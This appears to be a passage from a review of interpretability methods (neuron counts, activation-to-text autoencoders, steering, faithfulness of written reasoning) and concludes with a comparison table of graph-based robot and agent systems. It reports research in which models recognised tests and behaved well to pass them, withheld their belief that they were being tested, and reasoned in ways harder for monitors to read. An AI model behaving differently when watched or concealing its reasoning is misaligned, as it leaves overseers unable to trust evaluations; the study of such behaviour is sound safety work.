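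Size is a much greater obstacle for networks. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model has to keep for each token (a word or piece of a word) so that its prediction error rises by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the necessary share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. For a single token in the largest model, reading the descriptions of those neurons at ten seconds each would take 33 days without a break. Cammarata's findings therefore strengthen the case that networks are decomposable, in Lipton's sense, far more than the case that they are simulatable.

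### Reading and changing a network's internal activity

Inspectors don't always need a complete account. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for translating a language model's internal activity directly into text. One copy of the model writes a description of the activity, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activity.

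It doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being readable or true, so the two copies could in principle converge on wording that helps the reconstruction but misleads a person. The researchers therefore checked their case studies with other methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and these agents did better than agents without it. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a simpler tool, a "lens" that lists the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation.

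Other methods change a model's internal activity instead of reading it. Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and found none. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explain that the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's researchers identified a pattern of activity associated with being tested and subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. An inspector who could only watch the model's actions would have had no sign that recognising the tests was affecting its behaviour.

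Single neurons can also be useful for inspecting and steering models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that suitable neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also report that adjusting neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as methods that need training. This result weakens the premise that only a graph allows predictable edits. But removing a branch from an And-Or graph takes one deletion, while Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons.

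The largest laboratories have moved towards these practical uses. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering by December 2025. A year later, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had long aimed to break networks down into understandable parts and explain fully how the parts interact. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months, such as detecting misaligned behaviour as it happens and tracing its causes. Tools that translate network activity into text already support some of Anthropic's monitors, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

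All of these results come from language and image models. Some of the tools may carry over to vision-language-action models, many of which are built on a language model. But a neuron that helps set the angle of a robot's wrist may have no short description in words, and misreading it could matter within a fraction of a second. Bauer and colleagues' study shows that people can already group a robot network's activity into captioned behaviours, though this is much coarser than describing each neuron.

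### Whether written reasoning is faithful

Language models often write out their reasoning before they act. Anyone who knows the language can read this text, so it looks even easier to inspect than a graph. But like a graph drawn alongside a robot controlled by a neural network, the text may leave out or misstate what produced the action.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found direct evidence of omissions when they examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Their translations revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Lindsey reports that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As models improve, reading what they write may therefore become less effective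 for catching problems.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly warns that many monitoring techniques have poorly understood limits, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops. Written reasoning is still useful because a model's written plan to break a rule warns its overseers, but the absence of such a plan is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

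Web agents such as StructuredAgent have both a tree and written reasons. The code follows the tree, so the tree is a good record of which sub-goals the agent pursued and in what order. The code doesn't follow the reasons, so they can be false even when the tree is correct. For example, the agent might write that it chose Recipe B for its better rating when the model really chose it because it came first on the page. An operator could test this by swapping the order of the recipes while keeping their ratings the same. If the agent then chose Recipe A, its stated reason would be a poor guide to its choices.

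### The cases side by side

The table shows how far the main systems meet the conditions for a useful inspection. "Opaque" includes anything that a person can't learn from the graph, even if a programmer could find it in the code.

| System | What the graph controls | Who supplied the labels | What stays opaque | What was tested on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video question answering | which interpretations and answers are possible | researchers | why the detectors found what they did | guesses about hidden fluents, in related work; not understanding of the graph |
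| Cloth folding | order of the folds, in the versions that ran on a robot | demonstrators' speech for some nodes, in one version | perception, grip and arm movements | quality of the folds; not understanding of the graph |
| Bottle opening | next action, together with the touch network | researchers | the touch network's eight numbers | trust and prediction of the next action |
| Cooking with a partner | both partners' planned steps, and when to explain | researchers | recognition of objects, if the robot left its video game | speed and opinions of the robot |
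| X-ToM | interpretation of the photograph and content of explanations | researchers | part detectors, and the network that chooses what to reveal | prediction of the system's successes and failures |
| Graph mined from an image network | nothing in the original network | annotators, for parts and views only | thousands of unnamed patterns | nothing; people only supplied labels |
| AOGNet | wiring of the network | nobody | what each group of channels represents | nothing |
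| StructuredAgent | order of sub-goals, alternatives and retries | a language model | why the model wrote each node | nothing about reading the tree; a person only marked answers |
| ReAcTree | how the agents divide up and combine their work | a language model | each agent's choice of actions | nothing |
| Expanding And-Or graph | next action, and the response to foreseen failures | designers | the search for a path for each arm | nothing |
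| Behavior Graphs | nothing; a program draws the graph afterwards | a vision-language model | how the network chooses movements | choice of new demonstrations, effort and time pressure |
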